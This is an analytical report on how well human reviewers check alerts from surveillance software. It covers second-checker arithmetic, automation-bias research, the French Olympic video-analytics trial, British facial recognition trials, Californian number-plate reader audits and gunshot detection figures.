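Whether a second checker is worthwhile depends on the share of alerts that are correct. If half of 1,000 alerts are false, an independent second checker stops 80 more false matches and loses 45 more true ones. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. At the rates in the table, a lone checker would wrongly confirm two of the ten. A second checker would prevent one or two of those errors and lose about 186 true matches. The alert count is real but the error rates are invented, and officers on the street have more to go on than two pictures. Still, the example shows why a force with few false alerts might resist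 requiring a second checker. It would have to weigh missing 186 wanted people against stopping one or two innocent people.

If the correlation between the two checkers' decisions is the same for true and false matches, it does not change how many true matches are lost for each error prevented. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker prevents half as many errors and loses half as many true matches as an independent checker would, but takes the same amount of staff time.

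Two people can make the same errors without speaking to each other. If one false match in five were a near double that fooled everybody and the other four fooled nobody, each checker would err on 20% of false matches, and so would the two together. Real pairs of faces are less extreme, but some are harder than others for everyone, so the 4% error rate expected from independent errors is a best case even for checkers in separate rooms.

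### When people share the watch

Experiments on crews give little support for the idea that pairs make fewer errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, both with automated aids that sometimes failed. Crews were as prone as individuals to omission and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

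One explanation is that people check less when someone else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews the few relevant experiments. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, and the researchers suspected reduced effort but did not measure it. Other researchers measured effort in a simulated chemical plant by recording each time a participant verified an automated decision. People verified fewer decisions when they worked in pairs. In one of these studies, the drop was so large that two people together did not cover significantly more decisions than one person alone.

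Two checkers can do worse than one if each makes less effort. Suppose a careful look catches 80% of false matches, and a checker who does not look confirms the match. A lone checker who always looks misses 20% of false matches. If two checkers each look at a random half of the cases, each misses 60%, and 36% get past both. The pair does better than the lone checker only if each looks carefully at more than about 69% of the matches.

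These experiments are closer to a control room where two operators watch the same screens than to a face-match check, where each checker must enter a verdict on every case. A face checker can't leave a case entirely to a colleague, but can press "confirm" without comparing the faces. Most of the research also had two people working at the same time, whereas a second face checker may start after the first has finished.

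### Pooling separate judgements

The evidence for a gain comes from studies in which people made their judgements separately and researchers combined them afterwards. *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (White, Burton and Kemp, 2013) tested whether spreading a face-matching task across a group would improve accuracy. Carragher and Hancock, citing this work and a later study, say that averaging many observers' judgements gives better results than the best individuals achieve. They also report that Phillips and colleagues, in a 2018 comparison of forensic examiners, other skilled observers and algorithms, found that averaging human and algorithm judgements was more accurate than using either alone.

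Pooling combines the algorithm's judgment with one the person made without seeing it. In the experiments where people saw the algorithm's verdict first, the average person with its help was less accurate than the algorithm alone. Seeing the verdict first may account for much of the difference from pooling, but the method of combination matters too. Averaging takes into account how sure each judge is, so a confident reviewer can outweigh a hesitant one, and unrelated mistakes partly cancel, whether they are false matches or missed ones. The two-person rule uses only a yes or no from each person, and it reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

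If two checkers disagree, a third person who has seen neither verdict could decide, which would recover some of the true matches that the rule loses. With the rates above and unrelated errors, this arrangement confirms 10.4% of false matches and 97.2% of true ones, better than a lone checker on both counts. Every match that leads to action still has two human confirmations. The arrangement takes more staff time, because at these rates two checkers would disagree about 32% of false matches and 18% of true ones.

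Howard and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs who talked to each other matched faces better than individuals did. But a pair did no better than its stronger member, or did worse than it would have if the two people's errors had been unrelated. Discussion seems to let the better judge prevail, which helps if the organisation does not know who that is.

### Keeping the second judgement separate

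The label experiments allow a rough estimate of how seeing the first checker's answer affects the second. In the second experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, students accepted 31% of pairs of different people when they saw no verdict and 52% when the label read "same". If neither checker sees a verdict, both accept about 10% of false matches (0.31 × 0.31). If the second sees the first's "same", both accept about 16% (0.31 × 0.52). Howard and colleagues found a smaller effect, which gives 3.6% and 4.8%. On these estimates, seeing the first verdict raises the number of false matches that pass both checkers by a third to two-thirds. Both estimates ignore the faces that fool everybody, and both assume that a label in a laboratory influences people as much as a colleague's answer does.

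The effect could easily be larger at work. The participants only had to compare faces, while a busy operator who sees that a colleague has confirmed a match has a reason to skip the comparison. If skipping it became a habit, the pair would move towards the bottom row of the table, where the second check is a formality. A junior operator may also hesitate to contradict a supervisor.

Hiding the first verdict from the second checker takes almost no effort, so it should be the first requirement. The experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests a second. Their participants judged independently at first, then changed correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict. The system should therefore store each checker's answer before showing anyone the other's, and a disagreement should go to a third person or stop the action. If the two checkers first confer until they agree, some of the independence is lost.

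Both checkers will usually still know that the software has reported a match, since otherwise there would be nothing to check. This shared influence can outweigh their influence on each other. If two students each accepted 52% of the false matches under a "same" label, without seeing one another's answers, both would accept 27% of them. That is nearly three times the figure for two students who saw no label. Two blind checkers are better than one under those conditions, but their joint error rate is far above the 4% of the textbook case.

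Choosing checkers who make different mistakes would lower the overlap further. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners with super-recognisers, who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces. The two groups were similarly accurate, but super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while examiners worked slowly and leaned neither way. Two super-recognisers might therefore both tend to confirm a match, and pairing one with an examiner would be a better safeguard. However, the examiners' slower method suits searching recorded footage more than checking a live alert about someone who is walking away.

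A control room can test how often two checkers make the same mistakes by mixing known false matches into the queue. If each checker confirms 20% of them, a share confirmed by both of about 4% means that their errors are independent, while a share near 20% means that the second check catches almost nothing the first missed.

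## Observation of control rooms and police operations

Researchers who have visited real control rooms describe a messier job than the one in laboratory studies, where participants have a clear task and working equipment. For *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), Hina Keval and Angela Sasse conducted structured observations in 13 camera control rooms and interviewed 13 managers and 38 operators. They found too many cameras, too few operators, poorly configured technology, poor-quality recordings, systems that did not work together, and bad communication between the people responsible. Earlier researchers had reported the same failures, but Keval and Sasse found that the design of control rooms had not improved in the previous ten years.

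Suppliers now offer video analytics as a remedy for the persistent shortage of operators. France's national railway company, SNCF, for example, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. Analytics add another system to a badly organised control room without fixing its organisation, and the same few people have to deal with the alerts.

Observers can see who receives an alert, what else that person has to do and whether anyone is free to respond. Laboratory experiments rarely cover these conditions. Observers learn much less about error rates, because they may not be able to tell whether an alert that an operator closed was real, and they will not know about events that both the software and the operator missed.

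### The French Olympic experiment

A French law of May 2023 allowed police, fire services and the security staff of two public transport companies to run video analytics on public cameras, but only to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. A decree listed eight things the software could flag: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, intrusions into forbidden zones, people on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. The law banned facial recognition. Under its principle of "human primacy", the software could only send alerts, people had to supervise it at all times, and no decision about an individual could rest on its output alone. Most of these uses probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so this principle was the main legal guarantee of human oversight.

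The law also required an evaluation, which the Comité d'évaluation published as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Christian Vigouroux chaired the committee, which included members of parliament, academics, lawyers and representatives of the organisations using the software. Its members made about 30 visits between March 2024 and January 2025 and talked to the operators who handled the alerts. They did not see everything, partly because the Paris police told them too late about some Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles.

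Four organisations took part. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs most of the Paris metro, used software from the French company Wintics. The city of Cannes used a rival product from Videtics.

| User | Who reviewed the alerts | Training in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Paris police | Police video operators, at separate consoles in the command rooms | 2 hours |
| RATP | Security staff in a dedicated room, who called the security command post if an alert looked serious | About 1 hour |
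| SNCF | Eight volunteers from its video patrol, on their usual video system | Three sessions of 2 hours, including data protection and ethics |
| Cannes | Municipal police officers, one per shift during the film festival, in a separate room | One day for each event |

Cannes needed the separate room because the decree allowed only police officers to use the software in a city control room. The civilian staff who normally watched the cameras, and knew them best, could not take part. RATP also used a separate room, because sending alerts straight to the command post would have required more screens than it had space for.

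The committee counted 33 events, about 70 places and about 800 cameras. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review for the French Senate's law committee, gives the number of deployments as 47 in one passage, 33 in another and 37 in a third. This inconsistency is a reason for some caution about the more detailed counts too.

### How often the alerts were right

The four organisations set their own criteria for a correct alert. The table below shows alert precision, calculated from the counts they gave the committee.

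| User and period | Event | Alerts | False alarms | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 33% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 42 | 90% |
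| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The intrusion and overcrowding alerts were far more reliable than those in the first row of the warehouse example, at 2%. The base rate explains part of this, because people step into forbidden areas of a station much more often than burglars climb a warehouse fence. The committee also judged the software's technical performance satisfactory for these events. The software's errors on intrusions often came from perspective, because in a flat image the head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track.

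Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. The software flagged benches, signs, cleaning machines and puddles, and sometimes people who were sitting still, including homeless people. It could not tell one person from another, so it also missed some abandoned bags because another passenger was standing next to them. The committee found the results for fires and falls very unsatisfactory. Vehicle lights, illuminated signs and reflections at sunrise or sunset set off fire alerts, and in Cannes the software once mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

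The SNCF totals are inconsistent. The company classed more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts as correct, but it counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts over all six events. Even if all of those came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct object alerts and five overcrowding alerts gives 767, or 78%. A change in how the company defined a correct alert may explain this small gap, but it would also make the company's figures harder to compare with anyone else's.

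The false alarm rate depends heavily on how false alarms are defined. The committee separates technical false alarms, in which the software misclassified the scene, from operational ones, in which it correctly flagged something of no interest, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects and classed 102 as correct, but 81 of those were cleaning equipment. Only 21 alerts, or about 8%, were worth an operator's attention.

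### What operators did with the alerts

RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts in 20 days of the Olympics, or about 104 a day. The warehouse guard received almost as many, 102 a day, but three-quarters of RATP's alerts were correct. The operators passed 14 alerts to the security command post, about one in 150. The warehouse calculation assumed that every correct alert was worth a guard's trip, which seems much too generous given RATP's figures. A correct alert may concern someone who has already left, or a crowd that staff on the spot can already see. RATP gave the second explanation, saying its stations were full of security and event staff during the Games.

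Operators who dismiss a correct alert can therefore be doing their job well, which makes alert fatigue hard to detect from the logs. An operator who studied every clip and one who had stopped looking would both close nearly every alert. Someone would have to review a sample of the footage to tell them apart.

The working methods the committee describes suggest that RATP's operators examined the alerts. When in doubt, they checked in pairs and used neighbouring cameras for a second angle. RATP also told the committee that its response time after an alert had halved. At SNCF, an operator who received an alert could view any of the 11,000 fixed cameras in the stations around Paris to see what was happening. Most of these cameras had no analytics.

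In Cannes, by contrast, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days during the film festival in May 2024. The city assigned one officer per shift around the clock, so if the software ran all day, each officer faced an average of about 119 alerts an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The officers processed 25,639 alerts, none of which required anyone to go and look. They never reached the other 11,555, so nearly a third of the alerts had no human oversight, however good the reviewers were.

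The city and its supplier then chose better-placed cameras, improved the settings and raised the threshold. By the Christmas market in December, operators reported far fewer false alarms and said the alerts made more sense, although many were still wrong. The software now flagged patrolling soldiers' rifles, which it had missed earlier, and toy guns. Officers were sent to a scene in response to one alert, which was for a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair stall.

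| User | Interventions that followed an alert |
|---|---|
| Paris police | 1, for an intrusion at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne |
| SNCF | 7 in all: 3 before the Games, 3 during the Olympics and 1 during the Paralympics |
| RATP | "A few" among 62 cases passed to the command post |
| Cannes | 1 check, the funfair sword |

The Paris police also reported that the command room acted on 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts. The single intervention in the table comes from a stricter count, which includes only situations that needed a response and that nobody would have detected without the software. The committee called such cases extremely rare compared with the money and equipment involved. It added that it is also useful for an operator to check a doubtful scene and rule out a problem.

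The software was most helpful at Vaires-sur-Marne. The cameras watched an uninhabited island with no permanent patrol, officers on bicycles could reach it quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived. At one Olympic stadium, by contrast, a camera watched a side entrance where police were already checking people. SNCF left the software off in stations with the most security staff, where it would add little, and in stations where nobody could respond in time.

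Some of the failures Keval and Sasse had described recurred in Paris. Police operators worked with three different interfaces, had to watch the alert screen constantly because alerts made no sound, and kept the legally required log by hand in a spreadsheet. The police concluded that handling alerts took one operator's full attention, which was hard to spare during a major event.

Operators also lacked a power that effective oversight requires. They could reject each alert, but they could not pause the analysis on a camera that kept sending false ones. Changing the settings required an interior ministry official to be present. SNCF's operators asked to be able to switch off individual cameras themselves.

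The users disagreed about how much the software should show. The software reported the type of event and the camera but did not mark the part of the image that had set off the alert. RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF preferred its operators to examine the picture without the software directing their attention, which is a sensible guard against automation bias. However, this takes more time, because operators could not always easily find the reason for an alert.

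### The events nobody counted

Low false-alarm rates were partly a result of the settings. Users often set a high threshold for overcrowding, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and Cannes received no overcrowding alerts during its festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts of that type during the Olympics. Operators who receive no alerts cannot tell whether the crowd is calm or the software is not sensitive enough.

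To measure missed events, people would have had to watch the same footage and compare their findings with the software's. The committee asked several times for such checks on samples, but the users carried out only a few. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed events among the event types and cameras covered. When it looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, it found that none of the cameras set to detect overcrowding could have captured the crowd. The software had made no error, but the lack of an alert would have misled anyone who relied on it to cover the station.

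The Paris police made no such comparison at first. During a visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, committee members learned that the software had flagged two police patrols entering the forbidden zone. They asked whether it had missed any others, and a check of that day's movements showed that it had not. Detecting both patrols is encouraging, but two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The committee would also have liked staff to test whether the software raised an alert when they left a bag, staged an intrusion or simulated a fire.

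The counts also do not measure how often operators were wrong. The users' own staff decided which alerts were false, so if an operator mistook a real event for a false alarm, it would be counted as a software error. Only an independent review of the same clips could have found such mistakes.

### Praise from the users, caution from the evaluators

Dumont and de La Gontrie reported that all four organisations wanted to make the system permanent or at least continue the experiment. The Paris police described it as a great step forward despite a difficult start. In an internal SNCF survey, five of six operators wanted to continue. One of them had told the committee in April 2024 that the false alerts were not a nuisance, because the reason for them was always clear. A Paris police operator was less enthusiastic during the Olympics, saying, "It may be the future, not the present."

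These opinions follow the workload fairly closely. SNCF's operators, who were volunteers, received 1,552 alerts in 56 days, or about 28 a day between them. In Cannes, an officer might get that many in 15 minutes. The first test there left staff discouraged and doubtful of the system's value, but they viewed it more favourably once the alerts became fewer and more sensible. This pattern fits the research on alert fatigue, though it is not proof that workload caused the difference, because the four organisations had different tasks and used two different products.

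The praise and the poor results can both be accurate, because an operator with thousands of cameras may be glad of any hint about where to look, even if it almost never leads to an intervention. But operators' satisfaction is weak evidence of good oversight. They can like a system because it saves them effort, including the effort of checking, and they seldom learn about the events it missed.

The evaluation committee described the system's operational value as limited but real, and thought the experiment could not settle whether AI belongs in camera surveillance generally. Exceptional numbers of police were on duty during the Games, most deployments lasted only a few days, and three of the four users had tried the same product. Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial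 with stronger safeguards and training.

### The experiment becomes a longer-term programme

The experiment expired on 31 March 2025. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics set a new end date of 31 December 2027. On 30 January 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against Nice, which had not taken part in the experiment, in a dispute over algorithmic analysis of the city's camera footage. The evaluation committee had already warned that some local authorities seemed to be using such software unlawfully, outside the experiment.

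The government soon sought an extension, and in May 2026 the Senate approved one to the end of 2030 as part of RIPOST, a law-and-order bill. Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, co-author of the Senate review, objected that the software did not work for crowd movements and gave uneven results for abandoned objects, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it an indispensable tool that merely helps human operators facing many screens. Nuñez had headed the Paris police during the experiment and had told parliament in 2024 that he strongly favoured renewing it.

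In June, the lower house's law committee deleted the extension after Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°CL318*, cited the evaluation as a reason for deleting it. The government then proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore the extension, and the final law of 18 August 2026 includes it. According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a summary by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, authorities may now use the software even when there is no special event, around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. Each authorisation can last up to three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

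Longer deployments address one of the evaluation committee's criticisms, since users needed time to adjust the settings and learn the system. They also let staff stage tests over several weeks, which makes it easier to find out what the software misses. La Quadrature du Net pointed out in September that it was still unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue. According to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026), the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites. Such places usually have many staff on site, one of the conditions in which the software helped least.

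### Live facial recognition in London and South Wales

French operators decided whether a scene deserved attention. In live facial recognition, the operator decides whether two pictures show the same person, and a mistake can lead the police to stop the wrong person. Two British studies followed officers doing this work, but both describe early trials, and the software and procedures have changed since.

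Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live facial recognition, between June 2018 and February 2019. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they sat in the control rooms, accompanied officers on the street, and went to briefings and debriefings. They could analyse 42 alerts.

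| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Reviewers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Reviewers accepted it, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and confirmed the match | 8 |

Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verified matches. Nobody established the identities of the 16 people whom the reviewers rejected or the four who disappeared, so the 81% error rate often given in press reports goes further than the evidence. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 (64%) were not the person on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

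The same figures allow a rough test of the human check. If all 16 alerts the reviewers rejected were false, there were 30 known false alerts, and the reviewers caught just over half of them. The other 14 led officers to stop the wrong person. If some of the rejected alerts were genuine, the reviewers caught fewer false matches and also rejected real ones. The numbers are small, but this is one of the few cases in which outsiders recorded both the reviewers' decisions and what happened afterwards.

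Fussey and Murray explained the result partly by a "presumption to intervene". Officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, when they should have assessed it as a possible match. This is automation bias, and the working conditions encouraged it because the person was walking away, a team was waiting to act, and the operation was meant to find people on the list. An observer in the room could see how much thought went into accepting a match, while a log would record only that the reviewer had accepted it.

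Officers then did much of the checking on the street, by talking to the person and establishing who they were. This limited the harm but did not prevent it, because the police had already stopped 14 people because of someone else's photograph.

*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018), by Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University, covers the force's early deployments. The researchers suggested the name "assisted facial recognition" because an officer had to decide whether each match was good enough to act on. Officers needed that discretion at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, where the force's own figures show that 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were false, a precision of 7%. The researchers also saw the system slow down or freeze when crowds filled the picture, and perform worse in poor light.

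They still concluded that the technology could help police find suspects they would otherwise have missed, if the force invested heavily in it and changed how officers worked. Fussey, Davies and Innes later drew on the fieldwork from both trials in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021), arguing that officers' discretion shapes what the technology can do and that the technology influences whom officers regard as suspicious.

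Independent fieldwork of similar depth on today's larger deployments is hard to find, and most of the public evidence is the forces' own counts. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25, so its officers' working day is probably very different from the one Fussey and Murray saw. A presumption to intervene would now lead to few wrongful stops. The presumption might also be stronger, because officers who hardly ever see a wrong match have little reason to expect one, but only observing them at work could show whether it is.

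### A comparison from computer security

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the alarms that analysts review all day in computer security centres. The participants complained of very large numbers of false alarms. On closer questioning, many of these turned out to be what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the alarm had correctly detected something unusual that had a legitimate explanation, such as an employee doing an unusual but authorised task.

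This case resembles the French committee's example of the maintenance worker on the tracks. In both, the software lacked the context needed to recognize the event as harmless, and the operator supplied it. Interviews are good at uncovering this kind of reasoning but cannot measure it, because participants described their work from memory and the researchers did not check whether their judgments were correct.

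If a control room records operators' decisions only as "true" or "false", some operators will file the maintenance worker under one and some under the other, and the resulting precision figure will mean little. If the supplier also trains the software on these decisions, marking the worker as a false alarm teaches it to ignore people on the tracks. A third option, "correct but harmless", would avoid both problems.

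## Audits and official counts from deployed systems

The software logs every alert, and some police forces, auditors and companies publish the totals, occasionally noting what staff did next. These totals cover far more alerts than any experiment, and a longer period than the few days a researcher sees when visiting a control room. But busy officers or shop staff usually had to record the outcomes, and many left the outcome field blank. News reports have also drawn conclusions from the totals that go beyond what the original documents support.

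### Number-plate readers in three Californian cities

A number-plate reader sends an alert when a passing plate matches its hotlist, a list of plates linked to stolen cars, crimes or missing people. Some alerts are wrong because the software misread the plate, and others because the hotlist is out of date, for instance when police have found a stolen car but nobody has removed its entry.

Three Californian police departments that use cameras from the company Flock Safety have published figures on their alerts.

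| | Oakland | Los Angeles | Roseville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | August and September 2025 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Cameras behind the figures | 290 Flock cameras on poles | Axon cameras in about 1,500 police cars | Flock cameras that photograph cars from behind |
| Alerts | 1,099,837 | 50,180, on 5,911 plates | 1,427 |
| Alerts a day | about 3,000 | about 820 | about 2 |
| Errors counted | None published | 161 correct reads of cars that were not stolen | 1,011 misreads |
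| Check required before a stop | Officer compares plate and car, and looks up the record | Officer tries to verify the record | Dispatcher, agency that listed the car, then officer |

Oakland's police department switched off notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles because it did not have enough officers to respond to them as well as to emergency calls, according to its annual report, printed in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Carscoops (2026) reported this correctly, but the Hungarian news site Origo wrote that officers had ignored the large number of alerts.

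Those two categories made up 653,566 alerts, or 59% of the total. At the three minutes per alert assumed in the warehouse example, checking them would take about 90 hours a day, the work of nearly four people around the clock, not counting time spent driving out to look for cars. The department would like to receive these alerts only in quiet hours, but Flock has not yet built that feature.

Switching off an alert type is more transparent than letting officers ignore it, because managers know that nobody is responding and can tell the public. It also leaves officers more attention for other alerts. Apart from the two disabled categories, the official hotlists produced only 3,779 alerts in the year, about ten a day, for vehicles linked to felonies. But the department no longer has a human check on stolen-car alerts to evaluate.

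Oakland's figures don't show how many of its alerts were wrong. The department logs "success stories" (425 in 2025, including 162 arrests), but that log leaves out misread plates. Its yearly audit sampled 496 searches of the camera data to check whether officers had entered a case number and a crime, which tests compliance with the privacy rules but not the quality of the alerts. An April 2026 order requires officers to record every stop that follows an alert, with its outcome, so later reports could include mistaken stops.

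Alert counts also overstate the number of cars. Origo points out that each camera a listed car passes in Oakland sends its own alert. In Los Angeles, the 50,180 alerts concerned 5,911 plates, an average of more than eight per plate, partly because several police cars at the same scene scanned the same vehicle. Merging the repeats would save officers work without hiding any cars. Repeats also distort alert precision, since one wrong hotlist entry can produce dozens of wrong alerts.

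### What the Los Angeles audit found

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) analysed alerts from plate-reading cameras that Axon had built into police cars. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct reads of the plate for vehicles that later investigation showed were not stolen. The inspector general warned that such errors can lead to unnecessary stops and wrongful detentions, but did not report how many of the 161 drivers officers stopped. The figures nevertheless became widely known as a failure of cameras made by another company, Flock, and two press accounts do not match the review. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* tied the figures to the police department's decision to let its Flock contract expire, and Sims, in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras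 were wrong*, wrote that officers had pulled over 161 innocent people in two months.

Another widely quoted figure is an error rate of 32.3%, which appears in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* as roughly a one-in-three chance of pulling over an innocent person. It is the 161 divided by the sum of the 161 and the 337 alerts that led officers to a stolen car. This leaves out most of the alerts, including those for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates, where the recorded outcome was "no action taken".

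That entry means very little, because the software also records it when an officer selects nothing. As in RATP's logs, careful decisions and ignored alerts look the same. In another 1,182 cases, the recorded action did not match what had happened, often because several officers had entered different results for one incident. Alerts from the roof-mounted cameras on some cars had no recorded outcomes. The inspector general concluded that the data did not completely or accurately measure what officers did, and recommended a standard procedure for documenting stops that begin with an alert.

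The 161 cases show a limit of the human check. The software read the plate correctly and the hotlist is wrong, so an officer who compares the car's plate with the one on the list will find that they match. Looking up the record helps only if somebody has updated it. In Los Angeles, an entry stays in the state's database until the agency that made it removes it, and entries by the county sheriff have no expiry date. Oakland's order requires a fresh copy of the general hotlists at least once a day, so a car that the police return to its owner in the morning could still set off an alert in the afternoon.

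Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blames wrong alerts on the FBI's national database, whose structure he calls archaic. That is a fair reply for alerts caused by outdated entries, but not for those caused by misreads. According to Biometric Update, Flock has also described the Los Angeles decision not to renew its contract as a pause. Within a week of announcing that decision, the department was renegotiating the partnership with stronger privacy protections (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026).

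### Seven alerts in ten wrong, and no known wrongful stop

The police department in Roseville, near Sacramento, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies and found that the software had misread the license plate in 1,011 of them (71%). None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

Under the department's procedure, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers then look for the car, check the physical plate and read it back to the dispatcher. They may stop the driver only after the department has confirmed that an offence is still active. The call to the listing agency is the step that could catch an outdated entry.

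The cameras misread one man's plate at least six times, taking a 9 for an 8, and still did so after he removed a plate cover that officials suspected of causing the problem. In one week of April 2025, 16 of the 17 plates that the cameras flagged were wrong, according to Davis Vanguard, a Californian news site. Staff can quickly dismiss a false alarm they recognize, but after seeing this alert six times, they might also dismiss it when the car that really has the 8 on its plate drives past.

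Flock replied that Roseville's set-up was unusual. The city photographs only the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces, and its older cameras were higher and farther from the road than the company recommends. Flock says the cameras have improved greatly since 2024, but the department has not analysed enough recent data to confirm this.

The company also says that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If each of the seven characters on a standard Californian plate had an independent 96% chance of being read correctly, the whole plate would be right only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). Real errors probably cluster on dirty or badly lit plates, which would leave more plates entirely correct, but a per-character rate still overstates how often a camera reads a whole plate correctly. Because few passing cars are on a hotlist, even rare misreads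 can outnumber the real matches.

Some loose matching is deliberate. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes an explanation that police ask for alerts on partial matches because they sometimes know only part of a plate, and that officers are trained to compare the full plate themselves. The system is therefore designed to depend on that human check.

Roseville's record suggests that such a check can stop many false alerts. The department knows of no wrongful stops after 1,011 misreads. If its records are complete, the usual statistical upper limit is about three in 1,011, so the true rate was probably below 0.3%.

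The figures do not show that mandatory checking explains the difference from Los Angeles, because the department there also requires officers to try to verify alerts. Sims notes that California itself does not require this. Oakland's order is stricter than the Los Angeles rule. The departments also counted different errors. Comparing an alert with the photograph easily exposes a misread plate but not an outdated entry. Roseville does not report how many of its 416 correctly read plates belonged to cars that were no longer wanted, so its figures could be missing the kind of error found in Los Angeles.

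Working conditions differed too. Roseville's dispatchers received about two alerts a day and could telephone another agency about each one. Oakland could not do that for 1,800 stolen-car alerts a day. In Los Angeles, the load on each officer was light, with 820 alerts a day spread across 1,500 cars, or about one per car every two days, but the officers were on patrol and often busy with another incident. Roseville's staff also had good reason to distrust their alerts, while officers whose software usually reads plates correctly may be less suspicious. A city could test whether calling the listing agency helps by adding the call in only some districts and comparing the number of wrongful stops.

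### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, is made by the US company SoundThinking and uses microphones spread across a district. Software locates and classifies a loud bang, then the company's reviewers listen to the recording and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police.

Two city auditors compared ShotSpotter gunshot alerts with what officers found when they arrived. Chicago's Office of Inspector General counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% (*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, 2021). In June 2024, New York City's comptroller reported that police had confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month sampled. In June 2023, officers confirmed 13% of 940 alerts, judged 5% unfounded and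 could not determine whether the remaining 82% were shootings.

SoundThinking objects that an alert nobody can confirm is not necessarily false. Someone may fire into the air and drive away, and officers searching in the dark may miss the cartridge cases. An analysis the company commissioned put the system's accuracy at 97%, but that figure counts an alert as correct unless a police customer reports an error, and officers who find an empty street have little reason to report anything. The auditors instead count unconfirmed alerts as false, so the true precision could lie almost anywhere between 9% and 97%.

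Neither figure measures what the reviewers add. That would require knowing which recordings they rejected as fireworks or exhaust noise and how many of those were shots, and the police never receive an alert for a rejected recording. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024, but Oakland has kept it. Oakland police told the city's privacy commission in April 2026 that the system had been critical in finding exactly where shots were fired, and the six commissioners present endorsed their report.

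### Live facial recognition per scan and per alert

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the newest large set of figures on live facial recognition. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, the force ran 100 deployments at 43 places, scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, of which nine were wrong. The force reports the wrong alerts as 0.00065% of faces scanned. They were 3.1% of all alerts.

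| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Per face scanned | Per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
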